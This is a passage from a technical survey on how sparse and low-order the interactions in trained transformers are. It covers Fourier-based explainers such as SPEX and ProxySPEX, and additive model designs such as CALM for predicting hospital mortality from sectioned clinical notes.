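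*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) starts from the theorem and argues that, because attention layers don't learn additive models on their own, the additive form "has to be imposed". It takes a model that chooses between options and replaces its last stage with one that adds up a score from each position. The original version, trained in the same way, reached an accuracy of 0.960 to 0.972. With the additive stage, the best of three training runs reached 0.749 in Portuguese and 0.713 in English, and the worst reached 0.614 and 0.589.

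The paper got much better results with a compromise, letting the original final stage add a small correction to the sum and penalising large ones. The sum then accounted for more than 99% of the variation between options in a typical case, but accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points in Portuguese and 3.8 in English. The result was additive in positions but not in words, because attention mixes the words before the network adds up its scores. The score at the position of "good" may therefore depend on a "not" before it. Adding up a transformer's outputs gives an additive model of the text only if something stops attention from crossing between the terms. *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (2025) does this with CALM, a model that processes each segment of a document separately and averages the scores.

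## How sparse and how low-order the interactions in trained transformers are

Softmax attention makes tokens interact, but the non-additivity theorem leaves open how many interactions matter in a trained network and how many tokens each one involves. If only a few interactions matter and each involves few tokens, a short sum could still describe what the network does with a given text. Several research groups have tested this by masking parts of a prompt in many combinations and fitting sparse surrogates to the outputs. They found that a few hundred terms or fewer often reproduce most of the variation in the output. However, the fit is worse for long prompts and hard questions, and masking biases the results toward low-order interactions.

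### The Fourier expansion of a masked prompt

Take one prompt with $n$ inputs, such as words, sentences or image patches, and let $S$ be the set of inputs left visible. The output $f(S)$ is then a function of $n$ on/off bits. For a classifier, $f$ is usually the score of one class. For a model that writes text, researchers often use the log-probability of the answer it gave to the full prompt. Any such function has a Fourier expansion, with one coefficient $F(T)$ for every set $T$ of inputs:

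$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T), \qquad F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} f(S)$$

Each term adds its coefficient when an even number of the inputs in $T$ are visible and subtracts it when the number is odd. This is the functional ANOVA decomposition when each input is independently visible with probability 1/2, so the squared coefficients, excluding the constant, sum to the variance of the output over all masks.

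*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. Hiding "never" turns the praise into criticism. Suppose a classifier scores the sentence −1 when only one of the words "never" and "fails" is visible, and +1 when both or neither are. The last three columns show the sign of each Fourier term.

| Visible words | Score | "never" term | "fails" term | Pair term |
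|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | +1 | + | + | + |
| "never" | −1 | − | + | − |
| "fails" | −1 | + | − | − |
| Both | +1 | − | − | + |

Each coefficient is the average of the scores after each is multiplied by the sign in that coefficient's column. The constant and the coefficient for each single word are 0, and the coefficient for the pair is 1. Each word's Shapley value is also 0, because revealing the word first lowers the score by 2 and revealing it second raises the score by 2.

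A search that relies on heredity among these coefficients would check the single words, find nothing and stop. SIAN's search would find the pair. Switching on a word changes the output by −2 or +2, and SIAN's search squares these changes before averaging them, so they don't cancel.

Heredity also depends on how we write the function. With bits $a$ for "never" and $b$ for "fails", the same scores are $1 - 2a - 2b + 4ab$, which has a term for each word. Conversely, a function that equals 1 when both words are visible and 0 otherwise is the single product $ab$, but its four Fourier coefficients are 1/4 for the constant and the pair, and −1/4 for each word. A product of $k$ bits has $2^k$ Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for every subset, so a network that responds to intact phrases will show strong heredity in its Fourier coefficients.

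### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

A prompt with 100 inputs has about $10^{30}$ coefficients, and 79 million of them belong to sets of one to five inputs. Methods that check every set up to a chosen order become too slow at around 20 inputs. SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, handles about 1,000 by choosing its masks in a way that lets it decode the large coefficients from the outputs:

1. It draws eight random selections of inputs and combines them in every possible way, which gives 256 masks. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 numbers, called bins, each of which is the sum of a random share of the coefficients. If 100 coefficients are large, about two-thirds of them will be the only large one in their bin.
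2. To identify the set behind a large coefficient, it flips the same inputs in all 256 masks, hiding the visible ones and revealing the hidden ones, and queries the model again. A coefficient changes sign if the flip includes an odd number of its inputs. In the example, flipping "never" or "fails" changes the sign of the pair's coefficient, but flipping "impress" does not.
3. Flipping inputs one at a time would take 1,000 rounds for 1,000 inputs. SPEX instead uses an error-correcting code, of a type once common in digital communication, to pick 55 combinations of flips. The resulting signs identify any set of up to five inputs. Smaller coefficients in the same bin can make some of the signs wrong, but basic decoding still works if the size of the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most five.
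4. It does all this with three different random assignments of coefficients to bins. After decoding a coefficient in one assignment, it subtracts that coefficient from the bins it falls into in the other two. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its bin, so SPEX repeats the step until it can decode nothing more.

Coding theorists call the last step message passing because estimates pass between bins and coefficients. It is unrelated to message passing in graph networks.

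With these settings, a prompt of 93 to 215 inputs takes 31,488 queries, and one of 974 to 1,992 inputs takes 43,008. A reduced version with 64 masks per round needs a quarter as many. SPEX uses the Fourier expansion because an earlier algorithm that used products such as $ab$ failed in practice. The coefficient of a five-way product is an alternating sum of 32 outputs, so independent errors in the outputs combine into an error almost six times as large. A Fourier coefficient is an average, which reduces the errors.

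Kang and colleagues limited interaction size to five because most of the interactions they found were smaller than that. With this limit, their experiments cannot rule out larger ones.

### How well a hundred terms fit

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, and on two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. HotpotQA requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP requires counting, adding or sorting facts from a paragraph. Kang and colleagues measured fidelity as $R^2$, the share of the output variance that a surrogate reproduces on 10,000 new random masks. "All pairs" is a surrogate with a term for each input and each pair of inputs, and it is too slow to fit for long prompts. LIME has terms only for individual inputs.

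| Task and length | SPEX terms | SPEX | All pairs | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 209 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 114 | 0.82 | – | 0.63 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | – | 0.59 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 77 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | – | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 79 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
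| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | – | 0.53 |

For the longest reviews, SPEX explains 71% of the variance with fewer terms than there are words. This is strong evidence of sparsity in sentiment classification. The evidence is weaker for DROP, where almost half of the variance remains unexplained. The unexplained variance could come from many tiny coefficients or from interactions too large for SPEX to decode, and the fidelity figures don't show which. The single-input surrogates also do well on reviews, so much of the classifier's behaviour under masking is additive.

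HotpotQA comes with human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX recovered these sentences better than two methods limited to triples, and in one example with 128 sentences, its strongest triple was exactly the three labelled ones. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the labels don't show how the sentences combine. The labels can therefore confirm that SPEX found the right sentences, but not that the model used them jointly.

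In a case study, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a harmless version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. Asked whether "You should not pull the lever" is true or false, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a four-way interaction between the two uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever" that pushed towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted to the familiar version. The Llama model was right only 11.8% of the time, and SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the sentence about not having stretched. Removing that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though the sentence gives a reason for the correct answer. Measuring the effect of a change to the prompt provides better evidence than a plausible story about the interactions.

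They also applied SPEX to a model describing a photograph of a dog with a basketball, dividing the photograph into 48 patches. Patches of the dog interacted positively with patches of the ball, while patches of different parts of the dog interacted negatively with each other, a sign of redundancy.

### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of queries for one prompt is too many for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number about tenfold by using heredity. They first ran SPEX on 20 examples each of sentiment classification and image captioning until its fidelity exceeded 0.9. When they took each of the largest coefficients and removed one input from its set, an average of more than 80% of the resulting subsets also had coefficients among the largest.

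Single inputs inflate this figure, because their only smaller subset is the empty set, whose coefficient is the constant. In an example from the paper, the four largest coefficients belong to the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The first three count as complete and the last as half complete, so the rate is 87.5%, even though the list is missing one member of its only pair. A list made up mostly of single inputs would score above 80% whatever pairs it contained. Butler and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which counts a set only if *all* its subsets are on the list. This measure falls as the list grows, but they consider it high enough to support heredity.

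ProxySPEX hides randomly chosen inputs, records the model's outputs and trains boosted trees to predict the output from which inputs were hidden. Boosting builds many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. Querying the trees takes almost no compute, and an exact recursive rule gives their Fourier coefficients. At a split on input $i$, suppose a set of inputs has coefficient $v_L$ in the branch where $i$ is hidden and $v_R$ in the branch where $i$ is visible. The set's coefficient at the split is then $(v_L + v_R)/2$, and the coefficient of the same set with $i$ added is $(v_L - v_R)/2$.

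A tree for "never fails" might split on "never" first and then on "fails". In the branch where "never" is hidden, the scores are +1 without "fails" and −1 with it, so the coefficient for "fails" is 1. In the branch where "never" is visible, that coefficient is −1. Combining the branches gives coefficients of 0 for "fails" alone and 1 for the pair, as in the table.

In practice the trees may never find this pair. They grow greedily, choosing the split that reduces the error most, and a split on "never" doesn't reduce it because the average score is 0 on both sides. ProxySPEX can therefore miss the kind of interaction Kang and colleagues used to motivate SPEX, unless the words also have some effect on their own. Butler and colleagues confirm this weakness in a simulation, where boosted trees performed poorly on a function with ten random five-way Fourier terms and no smaller ones.

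For a prompt with $n$ inputs, ProxySPEX used between 2 and 8 times $n\log_2 n$ queries. For 100 inputs, that is about 1,300 to 5,300, compared with about 20,000 for SPEX, according to the paper. Fidelity was 15% to 25% higher than that of a sparse linear surrogate, which stopped improving as queries were added. Keeping only the 200 or so largest coefficients gave almost the same fidelity as keeping them all. ProxySPEX reduced running time less than it reduced queries, because fitting the trees also takes time. It was about three times as fast as SPEX on reviews and five times as fast on captions. The tests on questions used Llama models with 8 billion parameters according to the paper's main text, but 3 billion according to its appendix.

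### Captions, attention heads and training images

The captioning study used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Each example had 48 image patches and the words of a caption, 60 to 85 inputs in all. The output was CLIP's loss when picking out the picture's own caption from those of other pictures. ProxySPEX again matched SPEX with about a tenth of the queries, so sparsity under masking extends beyond text.

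Butler and colleagues also treated the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B as inputs. Working on three layers (96 heads) at a time, they switched off 5,000 random subsets of the heads and measured accuracy on 120 history questions for each subset. They used the surrogate to choose which heads to keep and tested the reduced model on the remaining 111 questions. This model did better than models reduced with a linear surrogate or with the best of 5,000 random subsets. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for more of the variance in deeper layers than in earlier ones.

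*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a simple additive model, without interactions, is enough to find the few most important heads. Its single-head method searched all 1,024 heads of a Llama model for the five most important in arithmetic. With 300 evaluations, it did about as well as ProxySPEX did with 500 evaluations on 96 heads. The result doesn't show that interactions between heads are weak, because ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its original budget.

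In a third study, Butler and colleagues treated the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, as the inputs. The output was how confidently a network trained on a subset of those images classified a test image. They used results from 300,000 networks that other researchers had trained. They found redundant groups of near-identical images, and synergistic groups that helped the network separate two classes. They acknowledge that their rule for telling redundant groups from synergistic ones is rough, since one "synergistic" group for a picture of a frog contained redundant pictures of birds.

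### A successor from 2026

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which keeps the boosted trees used by ProxySPEX but computes Shapley-style interaction scores directly from their leaves. ProxySPEX extracts Fourier coefficients from the trees, and has to discard some of them because the work quadruples with each extra tree level in the worst case. ProxySHAP avoids this problem and is often orders of magnitude faster at extracting interactions from the trees.

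It can also correct the trees' errors by using the same queries to estimate the interactions in the difference between the model and the trees. Thies and colleagues recommend this correction when there are fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of queries is much larger than $n^{k-1}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $k$ is the interaction order. With 100 inputs, that means well over 100 queries for pairs and well over 10,000 for triples. Otherwise, the noise in the correction can outweigh the error it removes.

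Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the best earlier regression method. On CLIP, with 200 image-caption pairs, ProxySHAP without its correction gave the best trade-off between explanation quality and running time. The correction made it about ten times slower without improving the results. Thies and colleagues also tried replacing the trees with a linear model that has a term for every interaction up to the chosen order. The linear model was often competitive and sometimes better, but it needs too many terms for long prompts or high orders.

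### AND and OR interactions

Another group of researchers measures sparsity with logical terms. An AND interaction contributes only when all its inputs are visible. It is the coefficient of a product, so "never fails" has AND interactions of −2 for each word and +4 for the pair. An OR interaction contributes when at least one of its inputs is visible. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) explains that it uses the AND formula with visible and hidden inputs exchanged. OR interactions suit redundant words. If a review scores 1 when "great", "superb" or both are visible, the score needs three AND terms (1, 1 and −1) but only one OR term.

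In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce a language model's output on every masked version of a prompt with little error. Ten inputs have 1,024 possible sets, so 3% would still be about 31 terms, three times the number of inputs. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) sampled 20 prompts for each combination of model and dataset and also found a few strong interactions and many negligible ones. Checking every masked version takes 1,024 queries for ten inputs and over a million for 20, so the test works only for short prompts or small selections of words.

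There is also a proof that AND interactions must be sparse under three conditions, summarised in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) and *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*. The network must have no interactions above some order, its average confidence must never fall as more of the input becomes visible, and masking must not reduce that confidence too quickly. The first condition assumes much of the conclusion, because with 20 inputs and a maximum order of three, at most 1,350 of about a million interactions can be non-zero. The second does not hold for the phrase "never fails", where the average score falls by 2 when one word becomes visible and rises again when both are. The conditions may well hold on average over long texts, but this has to be measured.

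The strongest reason for caution is how these studies separate AND from OR interactions. They split the output on each masked input into two parts, explain one with AND terms and the other with OR terms, and tune the split to make the interactions as sparse as possible. With ten inputs, about 2,000 terms are available to describe 1,024 outputs, so many exact descriptions exist and the procedure looks for a short one. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) tunes the split with a penalty like that of sparse regression, and also allows small parts of the output to be set aside as noise. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) found that tuned interactions were sparser than plain AND interactions from the same networks, so some of the sparsity comes from the extraction and not from the network. SPEX's results are less dramatic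 but easier to interpret, because each function has only one Fourier expansion.

### Why transformers might prefer low orders

Theorists have studied a related question, which is what kinds of function transformers learn easily. They often measure a function's sensitivity, the number of single bits in an input that would change the output if flipped. For a function with values −1 and 1, the average sensitivity equals

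$$\sum_T |T|\, F(T)^2$$

The squared coefficients of such a function add up to 1, so its sensitivity is the average order of its terms, with each term weighted by its squared coefficient. In "never fails", flipping either bit always changes the score, so the sensitivity is 2, which is the order of the only term. A bias towards low sensitivity is therefore a bias towards low-order interactions.

The standard hard case is parity, the function that indicates whether a string has an even number of ones. It has a single nonzero Fourier coefficient, so it is as sparse as a function can be, but that coefficient is of the highest possible order. Transformers can represent parity but fail to learn it in practice. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) give one reason in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. They prove that for long enough strings, a randomly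 initialised transformer almost surely has many inputs on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, so the parameter settings that compute it make up a vanishingly small part of all possible settings. Majority has exponentially many, because flipping one bit changes the result only when the vote is nearly tied, and transformers learned it reliably in the paper's experiments.

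Their theorem also rules out the function that copies the first bit, because flipping that bit always changes the output. Yet this function depends on only one input, so it has order 1 and is about the simplest additive model possible. A preference for low order therefore can't be the whole explanation. The theorem concerns strings of unlimited length, however, and networks can easily read the first word of a prompt of ordinary length.

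*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) connects sparsity and order to the amount of training data. Part of its bound on the error on new data grows in proportion to the number of Fourier terms times the cube of their order, so doubling the order multiplies this part by eight. The bound assumes a learner that finds solutions at least as small, and as stable under small changes to the weights, as one the paper constructs by hand. For ten pair terms on strings of 20 bits, the bound becomes informative at about 8,000 training examples if one part of it is estimated by experiment, but only at about 2 billion if every part is derived mathematically.

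They also show why writing out intermediate steps helps. A model that must give the parity of 20 bits at once has to learn a 20-way interaction. If it writes down the parity so far after each bit, every step combines just two bits. Their bound grows exponentially with string length when the model answers at once, and linearly when it writes out the steps.

This work also gives a reason to expect heredity. As *Sometimes less is more* (2026) recounts, gradient descent learns high-order terms more easily when it can reach them by a "staircase" such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, where each term adds one input to a term already learned. Parity over several bits has no lower-order terms to build on. However, *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that the preference for simple functions makes transformers fail to learn some functions when their input bits are noisy, although a model with the opposite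 bias might succeed.

These results concern strings of bits, whereas the bits in SPEX record which words are visible. The results make low-order surrogates for language models plausible but don't prove that they will fit.

### Higher orders come later in training

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, studied interaction order in real text without masking whole sets of words. They made approximate copies of a dataset, called clones, in which they capped the order of interactions between words. They trained ordinary transformers on the original text and tested them on the clones during training.

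To make the clones, Rende and colleagues used a simplified transformer whose attention weights depend only on the positions of the words. One layer of this model predicts a missing word from a sum of contributions by the other words, so it captures only pairwise interactions. Squaring the values between layers multiplies these contributions together. With two layers, the missing word can therefore depend on a product of two others, a three-way interaction, and each further layer doubles the number of words in the product. The maximum order with $n$ layers is $2^{n-1} + 1$, so models with two, four and six layers reach orders 3, 9 and 33. Rende and colleagues trained these models on short children's stories, then repeatedly replaced the words in 620 test stories, one at a time, with words generated by the models.

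A four-layer BERT-type transformer learned lower-order interactions before higher-order ones. Its error on the order-3 clone hardly changed after 10,000 training steps, while its error on the order-9 clone kept falling until about 30,000 steps and its error on the order-33 clone fell until training ended at 100,000. A BERT-type model trained on Wikipedia articles and a small GPT-style model showed the same sequence. The GPT-style model's error on the low-order clones levelled off within 500 steps. A three-layer version of the simplified transformer, trained on an artificial language with only four-way interactions, first matched the best possible pair model, then the best possible triple model, and finally the full language.

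The artificial case is convincing because Rende and colleagues knew the true interactions. The clones are harder to interpret. The order-3 clone contains text such as "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball", while the higher-order clones are closer to real stories. A model that keeps getting better at real text might improve for longest on the clone most like that text, regardless of interaction order. The clones also start from real stories, and Rende and colleagues acknowledge that some of the original structure may survive, although 70 rounds of replacement gave nearly the same results as 20.

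The finding that higher-order interactions still matter late in training is compatible with the low-order surrogates. Predicting any missing word in a story is a different task from rating one review, and a network can learn a nine-way interaction that has no effect on most prompts. For the same reasons, we can infer little about an architecture's interactions as a language model from a surrogate fitted to it as a classifier.

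### Half-hidden prompts

ProxySPEX hides each input with probability one half, and SPEX's masks also hide about half of the inputs. In a 300-word review, almost all such masks leave between 124 and 176 words visible, scattered through the text. The result is unlike normal writing, and the full review, with all 300 words visible, is far outside that range. A surrogate with an $R^2$ of 0.8 on these half-deleted reviews may be much less accurate for small edits to the original.

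Random masks also make high-order interactions look unimportant. A ten-word clause that affects the output only when complete is intact in one mask out of 1,024, so a single word with the same effect contributes about 256 times as much to the variance the surrogate has to explain. In real text, however, the clause is always intact. Some of the evidence that interactions are low-order may therefore be due to the masks rarely leaving longer phrases intact.

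Each surrogate also covers only one prompt, and each new prompt takes thousands more queries. Even for one prompt, 200 terms are hard to read. A Fourier term depends on whether the number of visible words is odd or even, which is not how people think about sentences. Converting to AND interactions helps, but one three-way Fourier term becomes seven AND terms and a constant. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues list readability as a limitation and call for better ways to display interactions. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) make the same complaint about methods that score every set up to a given order. Their paper, *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, stops at pairs and gives each pair two scores, one for how much the first word changes the importance of the second and one for the reverse. This makes the list easier to organise but leaves out separate terms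 for triples.

The language models in the SPEX and ProxySPEX experiments were DistilBERT, Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini, all much smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026. The GPT-4o mini study covered a single puzzle with a one-word answer. Newer models often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and hiding words in the prompt changes that reasoning, so the output is no longer a simple function of which words are visible.

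## Transformers built to be additive for tables and text

A transformer that is additive by design needs no surrogate, because every prediction is a sum of terms that can be read exactly. Softmax attention does not learn such a sum on its own, so the designer has to decide which inputs may attend to which. Attention can be unrestricted within a unit, such as a column of a table or a section of a medical note, as long as no information passes between units before their scores are added. Other designs let information pass between units but account for it separately.

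### Columns of a table

The obvious unit for an additive model of a table is the column. Thielmann, Reuter and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Additive Tabular Transformer Networks*, combined additive neural networks with transformers. They report that their model, NATT, predicts about as well as the best methods for tables and better than other interpretable ones. The additive form excludes interactions, so no column can change another column's contribution. It also limits the effect of attention. If a column supplies only one token, the softmax is taken over a single score, so the attention weight is always 1.

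Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, instead adapted a tabular transformer so that it can represent interactions while a reader can still identify the average effect of each column. This is difficult because a network that can represent any joint effect can also represent every single-column effect. A separate curve for income could therefore stay flat while the rest of the network captured income's effect. They give a theoretical argument that their model identifies the curves accurately. In their tests it did so even when the features interacted in complex ways, and its predictions matched those of black-box models.

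The curves are still only averages, so they don't show how one feature's effect depends on another. For $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are fair coin flips, the correct curve for $x_1$ has a slope of 2.5, but the effect of $x_1$ is 1 when $x_2$ is 0 and 4 when $x_2$ is 1.

Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, put limits on the hidden part. Their model is not a transformer, but it has a softmax gate that works much like attention. Each feature has several small networks, called experts, which see only that feature. The gate sees all the features and gives the experts of feature $i$ positive weights $r_{ik}$ that sum to 1:

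$$\hat{y} = \omega_0 + \sum_i o_i, \qquad o_i = \sum_k r_{ik}(x)\, g_{ik}(x_i)$$

The contribution $o_i$ is a weighted average of the experts' outputs, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them. This holds for any values of the other features, including combinations that never occurred in training.

In the running example, $x_1$ could have two experts, one giving $x_1$ and the other $4x_1$. The gate puts all the weight on the first when $x_2$ is 0 and on the second when $x_2$ is 1. Adding $2x_2$ then reproduces the function exactly, and a reader can see that $x_1 = 1$ always contributes between 1 and 4. But the model could instead assign the interaction to $x_2$, with experts $2x_2$ and $5x_2$, while $x_1$ always contributes exactly $x_1$. The predictions are identical, yet in the second version $x_1$ seems not to interact with anything. The bounds are true of the fitted model,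 but a reader can't use them to attribute an interaction to a particular feature.

A penalty with weight $\lambda$ pulls the experts of each feature together. To measure the effect, Xiong and colleagues compute roughly what share of the variance in a feature's contribution comes from that feature's own value, averaged over features. In the first version of the example, the contribution of $x_1$ takes the values 0, 0, 1 and 4, and $x_1$ itself accounts for 58% of their variance. A strictly additive model scores 1. These are the results for California house prices:

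| $\lambda$ | Additivity | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.522 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

The error was 0.572 for an ordinary neural additive model, 0.476 for the best model with pair terms and 0.443 for boosted trees. The experts nearly match the trees, but at the recommended $\lambda$ of 0.1, more than 40% of the variation in a typical feature's contribution comes from other features.

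Xiong and colleagues compare their model too favourably with models that have pair terms. They count one plot per feature as a full explanation of their own model, whereas a model with pair terms needs a heatmap for every pair. But each plot shows a range of possible contributions, and in the housing data that range is wide for longitudes between −120 and −119, where homes can be on the coast or far inland. To find where a particular home falls in that range, a reader has to consult the gate, which has a matrix of learned weights for every ordered pair of features.

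### CALM reads each section alone

Text has no columns, but many documents have sections with fixed headings. *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* uses these headings as the columns of its model, CALM. In the main experiment, the input is a hospital admission note with eight sections, such as Chief Complaint, Medical History and Physical Exam, and the task is to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. An ordinary classifier joins the sections into one text. CALM runs the same language model $f$ on each section $x_i$ separately:

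$$h_i = f(x_i), \qquad \ell_i = g_i(h_i), \qquad z = b + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell_i$$

The vector $h_i$ summarises the section, and the output head $g_i$ turns it into one score, or logit, for each class. CALM averages the logits over the $M$ sections, adds a constant $b$ and applies the softmax to get probabilities. All sections share the language model, but each has its own head, so "cancer" can count for more under Medical History than under Family History. With eight sections, if one section's logit for death is 4 higher than its logit for survival, that section adds 4/8 = 0.5 to the log-odds of death, whatever the other seven contain. The model stays additive after dividing by $M$ because the number of sections is fixed.

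Reading sections separately can also reduce computation, since the computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length. Eight sections of 200 tokens contain 8 × 200² = 320,000 ordered pairs of tokens, against 1,600² = 2,560,000 in the joined text, so attention takes an eighth of the computation. But processing sections of unequal length in one batch means padding them all to the length of the longest. With one section of 1,000 tokens and seven of 100, padding raises the number of pairs to 8 million, compared with 2.89 million for the joined text.

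To address this, the paper packs all the sections into one sequence and changes the attention mask so that a token can attend only to tokens in its own section. Position numbers restart in each section. The result is mathematically the same as running the model on each section separately. This never takes more computation than processing the joined text, and software that skips the masked blocks can reduce the computation to 1.07 million pairs in this example.

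### Adding pairs and learning from a black box

Some findings matter only in combination. The paper's example is a laboratory value that looks normal by itself but is worrying at the patient's age, which is in another section. Running the language model on every pair of sections would take 28 more passes over longer texts for eight sections. CALM² instead combines the summary vectors that CALM has already computed:

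$$\ell_{ij} = W_{ij}\,(U_i h_i \odot U_j h_j)$$

$$z = \frac{1-\beta}{M}\sum_i \ell_i + \frac{\beta}{\binom{M}{2}}\sum_{i<j} \ell_{ij}$$

The matrices $U_i$ and $U_j$ shrink each summary to $R$ numbers, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Suppose one entry is 1 when the laboratory section reports a high-normal value and the matching entry is 1 when the other section describes an elderly patient. Their product is 1 only if both are true. $W_{ij}$ then turns the $R$ products into class logits, and $\beta$ scales the contribution of the pairs. With two classes and $R = 8$, each pair needs only 16 weights of its own, whereas a separate weight for every product of entries from two vectors of 4,096 numbers would require almost 17 million weights per class.

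The paper's formula does not keep single-section effects out of these pair terms. If one of the $R$ numbers for a section hardly varies, its product with another section's number depends almost entirely on that other section. A reader would therefore have to purify the pair terms before treating them as interactions, and free text has no simple table to purify.

CALM-Distill keeps the original CALM form and changes only the training. An ordinary fine-tuned classifier serves as the teacher, and CALM learns to match the teacher's probabilities as well as the true outcomes:

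$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, q^{\text{CALM}}\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, and KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The temperature $T$ divides the logits before the softmax. With the paper's setting of $T = 2$, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 instead of 0.88 and 0.12. The teacher's predictions contain information that the outcomes lack. If two patients survived but the teacher predicted a 5% risk of death for one and 45% for the other, CALM can learn that the second was much sicker.

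### How much accuracy CALM loses

The main measure is AUC-PR, the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of flagged patients who died) against recall (the share of deaths flagged). A random ranking has an AUC-PR about equal to the share of patients who died, which is 0.10 in the test set of admission notes (MIMIC-III). In the Long Clinical Document (LCD) benchmark, where models use notes with 22 sections to predict death within 30 days of discharge, the share is 0.03.

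| Data | Language model | Fine-tuning | CALM | Best CALM² | Best CALM-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.457 | 0.448 | 0.464 | 0.454 |
| MIMIC-III | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.494 | 0.470 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| MIMIC-III | Qwen3-8B | 0.532 | 0.496 | 0.504 | 0.517 |
| MIMIC-III | Phi-3.5-mini | 0.522 | 0.482 | 0.480 | 0.503 |
| MIMIC-III | Gemma-3-4B | 0.510 | 0.481 | 0.500 | 0.524 |
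| LCD | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.251 | 0.262 | – | – |
| LCD | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.258 | 0.268 | – | – |
| LCD | Gemma-3-4B | 0.267 | 0.276 | – | – |
| LCD | MedGemma-4B | 0.249 | 0.251 | – | – |

The abstract describes CALM's performance as "comparable" to that of conventional classifiers. For Qwen3-8B on MIMIC-III, CALM loses about 8% of the fine-tuned model's gain over a random ranking, which many hospitals might accept. But CALM did worse than fine-tuning in all 14 comparisons, which covered seven language models on both the admission notes and a version of them rewritten as 50 questions and answers. This was true on AUC-PR and on both other accuracy measures. Within the Qwen family, the gap on MIMIC-III also grows with model size, from 0.009 to 0.024 to 0.036. The additive 8-billion-parameter model is about as accurate as the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter one.

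On LCD, CALM has the higher AUC-PR with all four language models, but on the other two measures it does better in only three of eight comparisons. The AUC-PR margins are small and the test set includes only 261 deaths, so "comparable" is a fair description. Because the training set has only 2,534 long notes, the restriction may help by preventing overfitting, as it seemed to do for SIAN on some tables.

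The paper also reports that CALM² outperforms CALM. That is true of the best CALM² setting for four of the five language models, but the paper reports test results for all four settings tried with each model, and ten of these 20 results are above plain CALM. For Qwen3-8B, two settings scored 0.504 and 0.503 and the other two 0.485 and 0.482, compared with 0.496 without pairs. On this evidence, it is hard to say that the pair terms help at all.

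Distillation is more reliable, with 14 of 15 results above plain CALM. For Qwen3-8B, it recovers 0.021 of the 0.036 that CALM lost. Like plain CALM, the distilled model has no interactions between sections, so more than half of CALM's loss with this model must come from how it was trained rather than from the additive form. The gap between CALM and fine-tuning therefore overstates how much these interactions matter. However, training CALM from the fine-tuned classifier's weights made it worse, with a best score of 0.408 for Qwen3-8B.

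The choice of units can reduce performance more than additivity does. Rewriting the notes as 50 short answers lowered the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B's score from 0.532 to 0.467, and the additive form then lowered it by only another 0.016. The rewriting made CALM's terms much easier to read, but most of the drop came from information the short answers left out.

### Is each term still a black box?

A critic can object that each of CALM's eight terms is itself a black box. Each term comes from a language model with up to 8 billion parameters, and the sum doesn't show why a section received its score.

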